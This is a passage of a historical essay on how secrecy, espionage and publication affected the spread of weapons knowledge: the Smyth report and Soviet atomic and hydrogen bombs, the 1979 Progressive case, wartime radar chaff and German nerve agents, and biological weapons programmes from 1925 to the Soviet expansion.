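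In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian translation of the Smyth Report with the American editions. The first edition, of about 1,000 copies, contained a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had nearly prevented the big plutonium reactors at Hanford from operating. Someone removed the sentence before the Princeton edition came out in September 1945. The Russian translators used the Princeton edition as their main text, yet they included the sentence. Kramish concluded that a Soviet expert had studied the book closely, and that the Americans could no longer hope their small slips had gone unnoticed. Wellerstein takes it as an example of how trying to hide something draws attention to it. But a reader of his blog found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in an American government reprint of 1947, so the translators may have taken it from the British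 edition. Kramish was probably right that they read carefully, but the sentence is weaker evidence of it than he thought.

The Smyth report did not settle everything in Moscow either. In November 1945 Beria sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to Copenhagen to put questions to Bohr that Kurchatov and others had prepared. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* prints the questions and Bohr's answers in translation. Several questions were about the methods the Americans used to enrich uranium, which Smyth had covered three months earlier. Others were about numbers, such as how many neutrons each fission releases, and Bohr answered only that it was more than two. Kurchatov noted in his evaluation that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work. So the Soviet physicists still wanted someone who had been there to confirm the general picture, even after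 they could read it in Smyth's report. Beria suspected disinformation everywhere, and he must have found an official American account of how to make a bomb at least as odd as a spy's report.

Beria later had a Russian counterpart to the Smyth report prepared for publication. It didn't appear until 2005, according to the website Military Review.

### How much time did the spies and the book save?

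The spies supplied about 1,000 pages of relevant material. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, independently told the Soviet Union that the simpler of the two American bomb designs wouldn't work with plutonium. Soviet scientists couldn't have learnt this by experiment because they had no plutonium to test. Yulii Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov were under pressure to be quick and decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. They tested the copy on 29 August 1949.

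But few people could use the spies' papers. Only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies saw them, after promising in writing to keep them secret, and Beria set up parallel laboratories to check their contents. The papers never gave the scale of anything, so nobody could tell from them how big a plant had to be. Kurchatov presented some of the contents in seminars as his own suggestions, and his colleagues repeated the research without knowing why he was so often right. The Smyth report had no such restrictions, and an engineer designing a factory could keep it on his desk. The report may therefore have been useful even where it told Kurchatov nothing new.

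Historians give only rough estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union. Gordin thinks it would have built a bomb without spies "in not much longer", because so much was public. Holloway agrees that it could have managed without them, though more slowly. An anonymous account on the site Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and Hall saved it one to two years, which is plausible, but gives no calculation.

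The largest obstacle to a Soviet bomb was material. In August 1945 the Soviet government didn't know where it would get enough uranium, and it didn't find the big deposits in East Germany until 1946. Soviet scientists had discovered 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought this alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. Later a plutonium reactor had to close for a year. A better design can't bring a test forward if there is no plutonium to put in it. Suppose that, with the spies' help, the design was ready a year before the plutonium, and that without them it would have taken 18 months longer. The test would then have been delayed by only six months, because the Soviets would have had to wait a year for plutonium anyway.

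These numbers are invented, but they show why months saved in a laboratory can't simply be subtracted from August 1949. Spies probably brought the Soviet test forward by between six months and two years. The Smyth report probably added no more than a few months, since the men in charge of the Soviet project already knew most of its contents from spies. A country without spies would have gained more from it, perhaps up to the one or two years that the rule for release allowed.

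The test surprised Americans, and many of them blamed leaks, but their own estimates had been poor. Groves expected a Soviet bomb in about 20 years, partly because he believed he had cornered the world's uranium, which he couldn't say in public. American intelligence estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to the CIA. Kurchatov had promised one for 1947, so by his timetable the bomb was two years late.

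### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms, and uses a fission bomb to start the reaction. It can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Physicists in the United States had discussed the idea since 1942, but American officials said nothing about it in public until after the first Soviet atomic test.

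On 1 November 1949, while arguing for stricter secrecy on a television programme, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Newspapers picked up the remark a few weeks later. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue working on the hydrogen bomb.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
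|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | | Terletsky asks Bohr about reports of a "super-bomb" |
| 1946 | Los Alamos conference reviews an early design | Physicists report that a hydrogen bomb is probably possible |
| 1948 | | Fuchs passes on the 1946 design and two groups start work |
| Summer 1949 | | Weapons scientists recommend going ahead, and Beria does nothing |
| August 1949 | | First atomic test |
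| November 1949 | Johnson's remark | |
| January 1950 | Truman's announcement | |
| February 1950 | | Stalin signs two decrees on the hydrogen bomb |
| November 1952 | Test of about 10 megatons | |
| August 1953 | | Test of about 400 kilotons |
| March 1954 | Test of about 15 megatons | |
| November 1955 | | Test of about 1.6 megatons |

Reports of a super-bomb had reached Moscow four years before Senator Johnson spoke, and the intelligence from Fuchs was much more specific than anything he said. Holloway's account of the Soviet decision doesn't mention Johnson. Johnson's remark mattered more in Washington, where it revealed a secret argument and so made it harder for Truman to decide quietly.

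Truman's announcement, by contrast, had an immediate effect in Moscow. As soon as it appeared in the *New York Times*, Beria asked Kurchatov and others to draft decrees, one on the bomb and one on producing the materials for it. Stalin received them in late February and signed them at once. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the enemy seemed likely to have a new and very powerful weapon, and that the Soviet Union needed one too, despite the difficulty and expense. This private letter is very strong evidence of racing.

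Truman's announcement of the American hydrogen bomb programme in January 1950 turned a Soviet study into a funded programme. It didn't start the Soviet work, because two groups were already at work in 1948, so a Federation of American Scientists newsletter (1994) is wrong to claim that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb on hearing of Edward Teller's project. Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) instead credits the success of the Soviet atomic test in August 1949. The test explains why Beria could turn to the hydrogen bomb in 1950, because he had put off everything else until the atomic bomb worked. But it doesn't explain why he did nothing for five months after the test and then acted within weeks of the announcement.

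Without the announcement, it seems most likely that Beria would have approved the programme within a year. His own scientists had recommended it, the atomic bomb was finished, and Igor Tamm's group had a promising design by Andrei Sakharov. There is also a small chance that approval would have taken much longer. The Soviet government wasn't sure what the American test of November 1952 had been, and it first got clear evidence of a very powerful American hydrogen bomb from the tests in the spring of 1954. If Stalin and his successors would have needed that evidence before paying for a programme, the announcement brought funding forward by four years.

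These estimates concern only the announcement, not whether the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb if the Americans had decided not to. Gordin thinks it almost certainly would have. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Holloway sees a strong element of imitation, with Soviet leaders reasoning, "They have this, we must have this." His evidence suggests that imitation explains the timing well, but the Soviet physicists' early work suggests that the idea would have survived without an American example.

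### Did the 1952 test give away the design?

Fuchs passed on a poor design. In 1951, long after he had left Los Alamos, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the method that made very large hydrogen bombs practical. Zeldovich's group, which received Fuchs's information, worked on the old approach, while Sakharov came up with his own design in the group that didn't receive it. *Thermonuclear milestones (1996)* concludes that espionage helped early Soviet theory but that many important ideas were independent. In this case, the stolen data may have slowed the Soviet Union somewhat.

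The Soviet Union had found a design like Teller and Ulam's by 1955. In an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) has reissued, Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews suggested that Soviet chemists may have learned the essential secret from the radioactive debris of the 1952 test. If they were right, the test itself was a data hazard, and keeping the documents secret couldn't have prevented the leak.

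According to History News Network, analysts can tell from a bomb's debris whether it used fusion as well as fission, and something about how its parts were arranged. After the Soviet test of August 1953, American aircraft collected the debris, and a panel under Hans Bethe concluded that the device had produced a substantial thermonuclear reaction but didn't deserve to be called a hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, find the habit of disparaging this bomb curious, since it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and an aircraft could drop it. They attribute the habit partly to nationalism.

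But the Soviet Union was much worse at collecting debris in 1952. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague gathered fresh snow to look for traces of the American test, and that a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. A memorandum written for Georgy Malenkov, who succeeded Stalin in 1953, said only that the test was probably thermonuclear or had a thermonuclear element, and didn't mention its power. By the spring of 1954 the Soviet Union was making regular sampling flights. The samples showed that the American tests that year were thermonuclear, but Holloway says Soviet scientists didn't work out the design from them.

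The best evidence that Soviet physicists didn't learn the design from American fallout is a letter to the Soviet leadership in early November 1955, shortly before the test of the new design. Kurchatov, Khariton and two officials wrote that they didn't know whether the Americans had the same idea but thought they probably did, judging by the size of the American explosions. If they had learned the design from the fallout, they would have had no reason to guess. *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) also revisits Hirsch and Mathews's article, which the same journal had translated for Sakharov's seventieth birthday. The letter is more persuasive than Khariton's later testimony because it wasn't written for historians, and he had an interest in defending his laboratory's originality.

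The 15-megaton American test of March 1954 still showed Soviet designers, by its power alone, that a much better bomb than Sakharov's first existed, much as Hiroshima had shown them that an atomic bomb was possible. They found the new design that spring. Some critics of Truman's decision have argued that without the 1952 test the Soviet Union would have taken much longer to build its 1955 bomb. The memorandum to Malenkov makes it unlikely that the 1952 test had this effect, but the 1954 test may have.

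### Britain, China and France

Three more states built hydrogen bombs before anyone published the American design. Their first successful tests provide a rough check on whether a capable state needs a publication to discover the design.

| State | First atomic test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
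| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

Britain had shared in the wartime project, but a 1946 American law cut its scientists off, and full cooperation resumed only after they had tested their own hydrogen bomb. According to Chinese accounts, a group under the physicist Yu Min found China's design in 1965, several years after Soviet advisers had left. France took the longest. A French engineer, Michel Carayol, had the right idea in early 1967, but his colleagues didn't recognise its value. By several French accounts, a British official let them know that September that it was correct. The official's hint was an attention hazard, because it showed the French which of their existing ideas mattered. It probably saved France some months, perhaps a year or more.

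All these states knew from the American and Soviet tests that a hydrogen bomb worked, and British scientists also studied debris from other countries' explosions. So the table can't show how long a state would take to think of a hydrogen bomb by itself. It does show that a state that had an atomic bomb and knew a hydrogen bomb was possible could find the secret part within about nine years without a magazine article describing it. China took less than three years, probably because its government gave the work a high priority early on.

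### The *Progressive* case, 1979

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland had no access to classified documents. He had worked out the principle from encyclopedias, interviews and visits to factories, and he wanted to show that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. When the Department of Energy saw the draft, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it.

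On 26 March Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. He accepted that the article wasn't a set of instructions and that building a hydrogen bomb needed large industrial resources. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by sparing it some false starts, and that the harm from wrongly allowing publication would be irreversible.

The ban lasted less than six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with much more sensitive detail on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where officials had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected public documents on nuclear weapons, sent a senator a letter describing the design as he understood it. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive*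 published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

Nobody has produced public evidence that a state built a hydrogen bomb sooner because of Morland or Hansen. The next state to claim a hydrogen bomb test was India, in 1998, and many foreign analysts doubt that the bomb worked as intended. North Korea made the same claim in 2017. Both claims came so long after 1979 that ignorance of the published principle can't have been the main obstacle for either country. The article may still have sped up either programme modestly, since weapons scientists could have read it and would have no reason to say so. A state with no atomic bomb had little immediate use for the article.

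If the article helped anyone, the lawsuit probably made it more useful. Without the lawsuit, a foreign weapons designer who found the article in an obscure magazine would have had to wonder whether a journalist without a physics degree had guessed correctly. By the autumn of 1979, he could have read in the newspapers that American officials had sworn in court that the article contained real secrets.

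## Radar chaff and nerve agents in the Second World War: discovery without publicity

Secret wartime work on chaff and nerve agents is a better test than the hydrogen bomb of how easily rivals find the same idea unaided, because neither side announced its discoveries. Chaff is a cloud of metal strips that blinds radar, and Britain, Germany and Japan each thought of it independently. Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the nerves' control of muscles, including those used for breathing. Germany discovered them and built up a large stock, and Britain and the United States learned of them only when they captured the stock in 1945.

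### Three inventions of chaff

A radar sends out radio waves and listens for the echo from an aircraft. A metal strip half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates and sends the waves back out, so even a small piece of foil returns a large echo. Thousands of strips falling slowly through the air hide the aircraft's echo among false ones. The Würzburg, the radar that aimed German anti-aircraft guns, worked at a wavelength of 53.6 centimetres, so the British cut their strips to 27 centimetres.

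In 1937 Gerald Touch, a British radar researcher, suggested hanging wires from balloons or parachutes to swamp a radar with echoes. The physicist R. V. Jones suggested dropping pieces of foil. Early in 1942 Joan Curran, at Britain's main radar laboratory, worked out a practical method of dropping bundles of strips from aircraft, which the head of the laboratory code-named Window. That February British raiders brought back parts of a German Würzburg radar from the French coast. These parts and later reconnaissance showed that German radars used no more than three frequency ranges, so strips cut to a few different lengths would be enough to jam them all.

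German engineers had the same idea and called it Düppel. *Düppel considerations*, a web page based on a German wartime chronology, lists a conference of professors on 19 January 1942 about countering the threat. It also lists an engineer pointing out that the strips can jam radar. That entry is dated August 1941, but it comes after the conference in the list and may be from 1942. Either way, the Germans knew of the idea by about the time Curran was working on it.

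In Japan a naval officer, Sudo Hajime, invented a form of chaff called "deceiving paper", which the navy first used in mid-1943 in night battles over the Solomon Islands. A shortage of aluminium limited its use. The Americans also developed a version, but the British had already told them about the idea, so theirs doesn't count as a separate discovery.

### Why both sides held it back

Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned that if the Royal Air Force used Window over Germany, the Luftwaffe would quickly copy it and could begin a new Blitz. The commanders of Britain's fighters and anti-aircraft guns, who would have had to fight that Blitz with radars blinded by chaff, kept Window out of use until July 1943. By then they expected new radars, working at much shorter wavelengths, to cope with German retaliation.

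According to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*, Germany had also considered chaff but abandoned it for fear of giving the RAF an effective tool against German radar. So for more than a year, each air force held back chaff to keep it from an enemy that already had it.

Secrecy probably hurt the Germans' own defences as well. *Düppel considerations* notes that the rules forbade any mention of Düppel. Work on countermeasures was slow. In October 1942 a section of the air ministry called for immediate action. In January 1943 a test station at Werneuchen reported on the problem and suggested using the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the target is moving, to distinguish fast aircraft from drifting foil. Engineers demonstrated such a device there on 10 August 1943, 17 days after the RAF first dropped Window on Hamburg. That raid came 18 months after the professors' conference.

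On that first night, 24 July, the RAF sent 791 bombers and lost 12. Searchlights wandered across the sky, and the night fighters' controllers couldn't tell bombers from foil. A press account in the *Heinl radio business letter* (1945) called the losses the lowest of any heavy attack on Germany until then. The Allied raids on Hamburg over the following week killed more than 40,000 civilians.

### The cost of waiting

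According to the website History Learning Site, the RAF could have expected to lose 6 per cent of its aircraft that night but lost 1.5 per cent. Six per cent of the 791 aircraft is about 47, so Window saved about 35 bombers.

Any estimate of the total losses from the delay is rough. In the 43 main raids of the Battle of the Ruhr, from March to July 1943, Bomber Command flew about 18,500 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) and lost about 870 bombers, or 4.7 per cent. At the Hamburg loss rate, it would have lost about 280. The difference is about 590 bombers and, since most carried seven men, roughly 4,000 airmen.

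This is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that the Germans would have taken at least five months to adapt, but they changed their tactics within weeks of Hamburg, partly by sending fighters towards the thickest clouds of foil, where the bombers were. By early 1944 British losses had reached record levels and a third of the bomber force had to stop operating. If the benefit had lasted only two months, the saving would have been about 240 bombers.

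The RAF could also surprise the Germans with Window only once. If it had done so in 1942, the Germans would have recovered by the summer of 1943, and the RAF would have suffered the heavy losses at Hamburg that Window prevented. The delay therefore postponed some of the benefit rather than losing all of it, and a larger force gained from it. On balance, the RAF could have lost anything from very few to several hundred bombers because of the delay. In return, the British had more time to get their new radars to the squadrons.

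The Luftwaffe dropped Düppel on a raid in October 1943, about eleven weeks after Hamburg. Lindemann had correctly predicted that Germany would retaliate in kind, but Germany already had the idea and didn't need to learn it from Window. Once the RAF had used the strips, Germany no longer had a reason to hold back its own. Window therefore brought forward Germany's use of chaff but not its discovery, perhaps by a year or more, since neither side had shown any sign of going first before the British did. The retaliation was much weaker than Lindemann had feared. In early 1944 German bombers dropped Düppel over London, but there were few of them and British fighters often found them anyway.

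Düppel worked better in the German raid on the Italian port of Bari on 2 December 1943. The raid set fire to an American ship, which the Allies had loaded with 2,000 mustard gas bombs so that they could retaliate if Germany used gas first. Because the cargo was secret, medical staff didn't know about the gas, and they wrapped contaminated sailors in blankets and gave them warm tea (von Hippel, 2022). The gas injured at least 617 servicemen, 83 of whom died.

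### Tabun

In December 1936, Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made a compound, later known as tabun, that was extremely poisonous to people. According to Jeffrey Lockwood, who wrote a history of insects as weapons, a Nazi decree required anyone with an invention with military potential to report it, and Schrader told the Army Weapons Office. In 1938 he made an even more toxic compound, sarin. A factory began producing tabun in 1942, and by 1944 Germany had made more than 12,000 tons, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*.

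Some of the groundwork for nerve agents was public. Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues (2025), in *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*, trace it to a doctoral student who made a close relative of tabun in 1898 but misidentified it. His supervisor described the compound correctly in a 1903 article, but neither of them noticed that it was poisonous. In 1932 two German chemists, Willy Lange and Gerda von Krueger, published a report that some related compounds were toxic. British chemists followed this up and in 1941 made their own nerve agent, which was much weaker than tabun.

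The Allies also heard rumours. In June 1942 a US War Department bulletin, Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942), passed on unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "nerve gas" in Russia. The army's chemical service commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with those properties, but that it was still investigating. The Germans had not used such a gas in Russia, but a gas of this type did exist. The Americans had laboratories and a large budget, and they took the idea seriously enough to look into it, yet three years later they still hadn't found tabun. The idea was not much of a hazard because it described the gas's effects on people but gave no clue about where to look among the vast number of possible compounds.

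Boczkowski and colleagues say that the Soviet chemist Martin Kabachnik made sarin in 1944 without help from the German work, and he won a Stalin Prize for it in 1946. Germany was therefore not the only country to discover nerve agents, though only Germany had them ready to use during the war.

### What Ambros told Hitler

According to a popular story, which Goebel (2023) tells as fact in *A History Of Chemical Warfare*, Germany held back its nerve agents because its chemists misinterpreted a gap in American journals. Flerov had correctly interpreted a similar absence of papers on uranium. In the story, papers on such poisons disappeared from the American press at the start of the war, and the Germans concluded that they had been censored and that the Americans had nerve agents too. The censors were supposedly protecting the insecticide DDT.

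The main witness is Otto Ambros, IG Farben's expert on poison gas, who described a conference with Hitler on 15 May 1943 while on trial at Nuremberg (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*). Ambros presented a table of what the army wanted, what industry produced and what was in stock. Production of most gases was less than half of what the army wanted. Hitler kept asking what the other side was doing. Ambros said that countries with plenty of raw material could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said that Germany had a monopoly in tabun. Ambros replied that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, since it had been in print as early as 1902 and sarin had appeared in patents. If Germany used these gases, he said, other countries would soon copy them and make far more.

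Ambros told the court that he had argued from what was in print. Von Hippel says only that Ambros's view "may have been" based on a gap in the journals, and cites a history by Robert Harris and Jeremy Paxman for the story. The DDT part of the story is also doubtful, because DDT belongs to a different chemical family, and censoring papers about it would not have removed papers on compounds like tabun. There may have been a real gap for another reason, since the Americans were secretly testing some 200 substances as weapons, including phosphorus compounds, but Ambros didn't mention a gap in his testimony.

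Ambros's claim about 1902 was nearly right if he meant the 1903 article. In HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, the chemist Frank Dinan says he searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no tabun, which is consistent with the article because it describes a related compound. Dinan thinks Ambros lied to Hitler deliberately, because as a member of the company's board he must have known that the patent was secret. Dinan may be right, but Ambros could also have believed that foreign chemists would arrive at tabun from published work, as the British had partly done.

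Ambros was a defendant answering his own lawyer's questions, and he had good reason to present himself as the man who prevented a gas war. HistoryNet credits the exchange to the memoirs of Albert Speer, who was at the conference, but its quotations match Ambros's testimony almost word for word, so they aren't independent evidence. Written records may never have existed. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz 2017) reports that military agencies and companies destroyed their papers on chemical weapons from the autumn of 1944 and gave orders only by word of mouth. It is reasonable to believe that Ambros gave some advice of this kind, since Speer was still alive and could have contradicted him, but the inference from silence is much less likely.

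It is also unclear whether the advice mattered. In his testimony, as reproduced on the history website PHDN, Ambros recalled that the same conference discussed an army plan to expand tabun production, which was to go ahead but was dropped a few months later. The question of using gas came up again in August 1944. Hitler had other reasons to refrain. Mustard gas had temporarily blinded him in 1918, and in May 1942 Churchill had publicly threatened to spread gas over Germany on the largest possible scale if Hitler used it against Russia. The Allies could have carried out that threat with mustard gas alone. Germany would probably have held back even if Ambros had agreed that it had a monopoly.

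### Why chaff spread and tabun did not

Neither side could see what the other's laboratories had done, so each guessed, and both guessed wrong. The British were afraid of teaching Germany about chaff, which it already knew about, and Ambros, if he was sincere, credited the Allies with knowledge of nerve agents that they didn't have.

Chaff was easier to discover than nerve agents. Any radio engineer knew that a piece of metal half a wavelength long makes a good aerial, and anyone with a radar could test the idea by dropping foil from an aircraft. Engineers in every country that relied on radar were already thinking about how an enemy might blind it. Chemists in the 1930s couldn't calculate how poisonous a new compound would be. They had to make it and notice the effect, and the two chemists who made a relative of tabun around 1900 missed it. Schrader noticed because his job was to find insecticides,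 and the decree brought an accident in a pesticide laboratory to the army's attention.

The delay between one country's discovery and another's was similar in the two cases. The first British suggestion of chaff came in 1937, and the first firm German date is January 1942, about five years later. Kabachnik arrived at sarin six years after Schrader. The larger difference was in how long it took to put the discovery to use. An air force can cut up foil within weeks, but Germany needed more than five years to get from tabun to a working factory, so a state that first thought of nerve agents in 1944 was too late to use them in the war.

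Publication would therefore have mattered much more for tabun than for chaff. If Schrader had published in 1937, the British and Americans could have known about nerve agents as strong as Germany's eight years earlier. But published findings can go unused for years. Lange and von Krueger's paper had been out for nine years when the British announced the weaker agent they had developed from it. If the British had also taken until 1941 to act on Schrader's paper, they would have gained four years. Either gain is far larger than any plausible gain from the Smyth report, and it would have gone to countries with excellent chemists. The usual argument that a capable state would have found the idea anyway is true of nerve agents only if the state is allowed several more years.

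Germany's nerve agents stopped being secret when the Allies captured them. Goebel reports that the Soviet Union dismantled the German tabun factory and took it home, and that the United States increased its own sarin production after learning that the Soviets had German technology. The American increase was an arms-race response to intelligence about a rival. The Soviet Union already had sarin in the laboratory, so it mainly gained from Germany the means to make nerve agents in quantity.

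## Biological weapons, 1925–1992: whether bans and warnings drew states in

Germany kept its nerve agents secret, but governments banned germ warfare publicly. The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits the use in war of poison gas and of "bacteriological methods". Poland insisted on adding germ warfare to a text about gas, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). The protocol belongs to the laws of war and did not in itself stop a state from acquiring or storing such weapons (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025).

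Some people suspect that bans and public warnings advertise the weapon. This would be an attention hazard, meaning that it draws attention to a known idea, since germ warfare was already known in 1925. The British War Cabinet had discussed it in February 1917, and a letter attached to the minutes, cited in Airminded's *Black death rain*, refers to newspaper reports of an incident at Constanza, on the Black Sea, the previous October. British intelligence was collecting reports of Soviet "bacteriological bombs" by late 1924, and any medical library held the basic bacteriology. So the test is whether a treaty or a magazine changed what a state decided to do.

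### Ishii and the Protocol

Shiro Ishii was the Japanese army doctor behind Unit 731, which experimented on prisoners and used biological weapons against Chinese cities. In a popular story, he reasoned that a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw must be worth having. In the version in Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program*, he saw the ban as an opportunity for Japan, which wanted to expand in East Asia. In the spring of 1928 he began a long foreign tour, collecting research from several countries, including the United States and Germany. He also argued that bacteria would be cheaper than other weapons. In 1932 the army opened a laboratory in Tokyo on his initiative, according to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*.

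The evidence for the story is poor, because Pacific Atrocities Education is a modern website and cites no document for Ishii's reasoning. A reader can't tell whether he said this in 1928, after the war or not at all. A memorandum or a colleague's diary from before 1932 would settle the matter. The dates fit the story, since the Protocol came into force in February 1928, shortly before he left. But they fit the argument about cost equally well, and that argument doesn't depend on a ban. Even if Ishii did mention the Protocol to his superiors, he was an ambitious officer asking for money and may only have used the ban to promote an idea he already had.

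The Soviet Union started a programme in the same years, and historians know more about its reasons. Yakov Fishman, who ran the Red Army's chemical agency from 1925, set up a small germ laboratory in Moscow as one of his first acts. In 1928 he sent a progress report to the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, and a secret decree then ordered offensive and defensive programmes. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, summarises the report's four parts, which covered feasibility, possible uses, organisation and defence, and none was about the Protocol.

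Soviet officers knew what disease could do to an army before the Protocol was signed. It had caused more Russian casualties than weapons had in the war with Japan, the First World War and the civil war. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet epidemiologist's estimate of 20 to 30 million typhus cases between 1918 and 1922, about a tenth of them fatal. The government ratified the Protocol in 1928, the year of the secret decree. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*, it treated the Protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first, which left it free to develop them. The Soviet programme also had little to do with an arms race. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that neither Germany nor the United States was an enemy in 1928, and says no other country then had such a programme.

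If the story about Ishii is true, the Tokyo laboratory may have opened a few years earlier because of the ban. The Soviet case makes it at least as likely that the ban did not affect the timing, since Ishii, a doctor who had toured foreign laboratories, had as much information to act on as Fishman did.

### Steed's secret papers

In the July 1934 issue of the magazine *The Nineteenth Century*, Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, quoted from what he said were secret papers of the German War Office. By his account, its "Air Gas Attack Department" had been running tests in London and Paris since 1931 to find out how to attack the underground railways with germs or gas. Steed wrote of the papers that he could "find no serious reason to doubt their genuineness", according to *Germs as New War Weapon*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past. The Spectator's *Poison Germs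 in War* reported that the editor of *The Nineteenth Century* had also examined the papers and agreed with him.

The German government called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity" and denied that either the papers or the department existed (Papers Past's *War Horrors* reprints the cable). In Britain, General Sir Ian Hamilton, who had commanded at Gallipoli, thought it unfair to single out the Germans. He wrote in a letter that every European general staff prepares for war "to the last bottle of poison" (Papers Past's *Modern Warfare*). If war came, he added, the blame would lie with those who persuaded nations that their neighbours had evil intentions. This is close to Jervis's point that voicing suspicion of a rival can be enough to start a race.

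Steed's allegation is unproven and, as a claim about a German plan to attack, probably false. Martin Hugh-Jones, an epidemiologist who wrote a history of the affair, was still unsure about it after years of work. In a letter to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, Hugh-Jones (1991) doubted that the papers were forged but did not rule it out. He had even wondered whether the Germans had forged them, but considered their response too inept for that. He thought the simplest explanation lay in an anecdote about the Paris Métro tests, which Meselson had passed on from the French scientist André Mayer. Even genuine papers would not prove that the tests took place or that Germany planned an attack, and historians have found little sign of a German offensive programme in the early 1930s.

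British ministers reacted calmly at first. On 4 July an MP asked what the government proposed to do. Stanley Baldwin, replying for the prime minister, said he had seen the allegations and the German denial, and that the government was already constantly monitoring the vulnerability of the London underground as part of its planning for air raids (Hansard (1934)). In 1936 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, set up a sub-committee on bacteriological warfare under its secretary, Sir Maurice Hankey. The sub-committee first concentrated on defence, including vaccine stocks and an emergency laboratory service for wartime epidemics. Britain began work on weapons only in 1940, when the bacteriologist Paul Fildes took charge of a team at Porton Down, the army's chemical warfare station.

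The article therefore preceded the sub-committee by two years and the weapons team by six. It probably helped bring germ warfare to officials' attention, but they had other reasons to think about it by 1936. Italy had just used gas in Abyssinia in defiance of the Protocol, and the British government was already planning for air raids on cities. Without Steed's article, Britain would surely have formed a sub-committee at the latest after Voroshilov's speech in February 1938. Western newspapers reported his statement that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and bacteria on an aggressor's soil if attacked with them. Soviet leaders thought the remark a gross indiscretion, since they had been claiming only to defend themselves against such weapons.

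Steed's article thus brought forward the British study by at most about two years, and possibly not at all. It brought forward the weapons programme by much less, if at all, because by 1940 Britain was at war with Germany and would anyway have wanted to know what the Germans could do. According to CSlide, an Oxford University website, George Merck also cited the article in November 1944, in his official history of the War Research Service, the agency that ran the early American programme. This is weak evidence that the article led to the American programme, because Merck was explaining a programme that already existed, and an old scare about German germs was a convenient way to begin.

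### The Soviet expansion

In 1969 the United States gave up its biological weapons, and American and foreign reporters watched it dispose of the stocks. The Soviet Union then secretly enlarged its programme until it was by far the largest in the world.

| Date | In public | In secret |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | President Nixon ends the American offensive programme | American intelligence tells Moscow, through a double agent, that the programme continues |
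| 1970 or early 1971 | | A leading Soviet biochemist reportedly urges the Communist Party's Central Committee to apply the new genetics to weapons |
| 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its opposition to a separate treaty on biological weapons | The Americans stop the false messages. At the end of the year the Central Committee approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Governments sign the Biological Weapons Convention | |
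| March 1975 | The convention comes into force | The Soviet Union breaks it from the first day |
| 1989 | | The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defects to Britain and describes the programme |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits that the programme existed | |

The Soviet decision came months before the convention was signed, so the signing can't have prompted it, although Soviet officials already knew what the convention was likely to contain. The Soviet Union had also worked on biological weapons for more than 40 years, so the idea wasn't new to it. The open question is why it chose to spend so much more, and on genetics in particular.

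Direct evidence is scarce because the Russian government still keeps the documents on the decision secret. Most of what historians know comes from scientists at Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work, and none of them had the clearance to learn what the leaders had discussed. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed many of them for their history of the programme.

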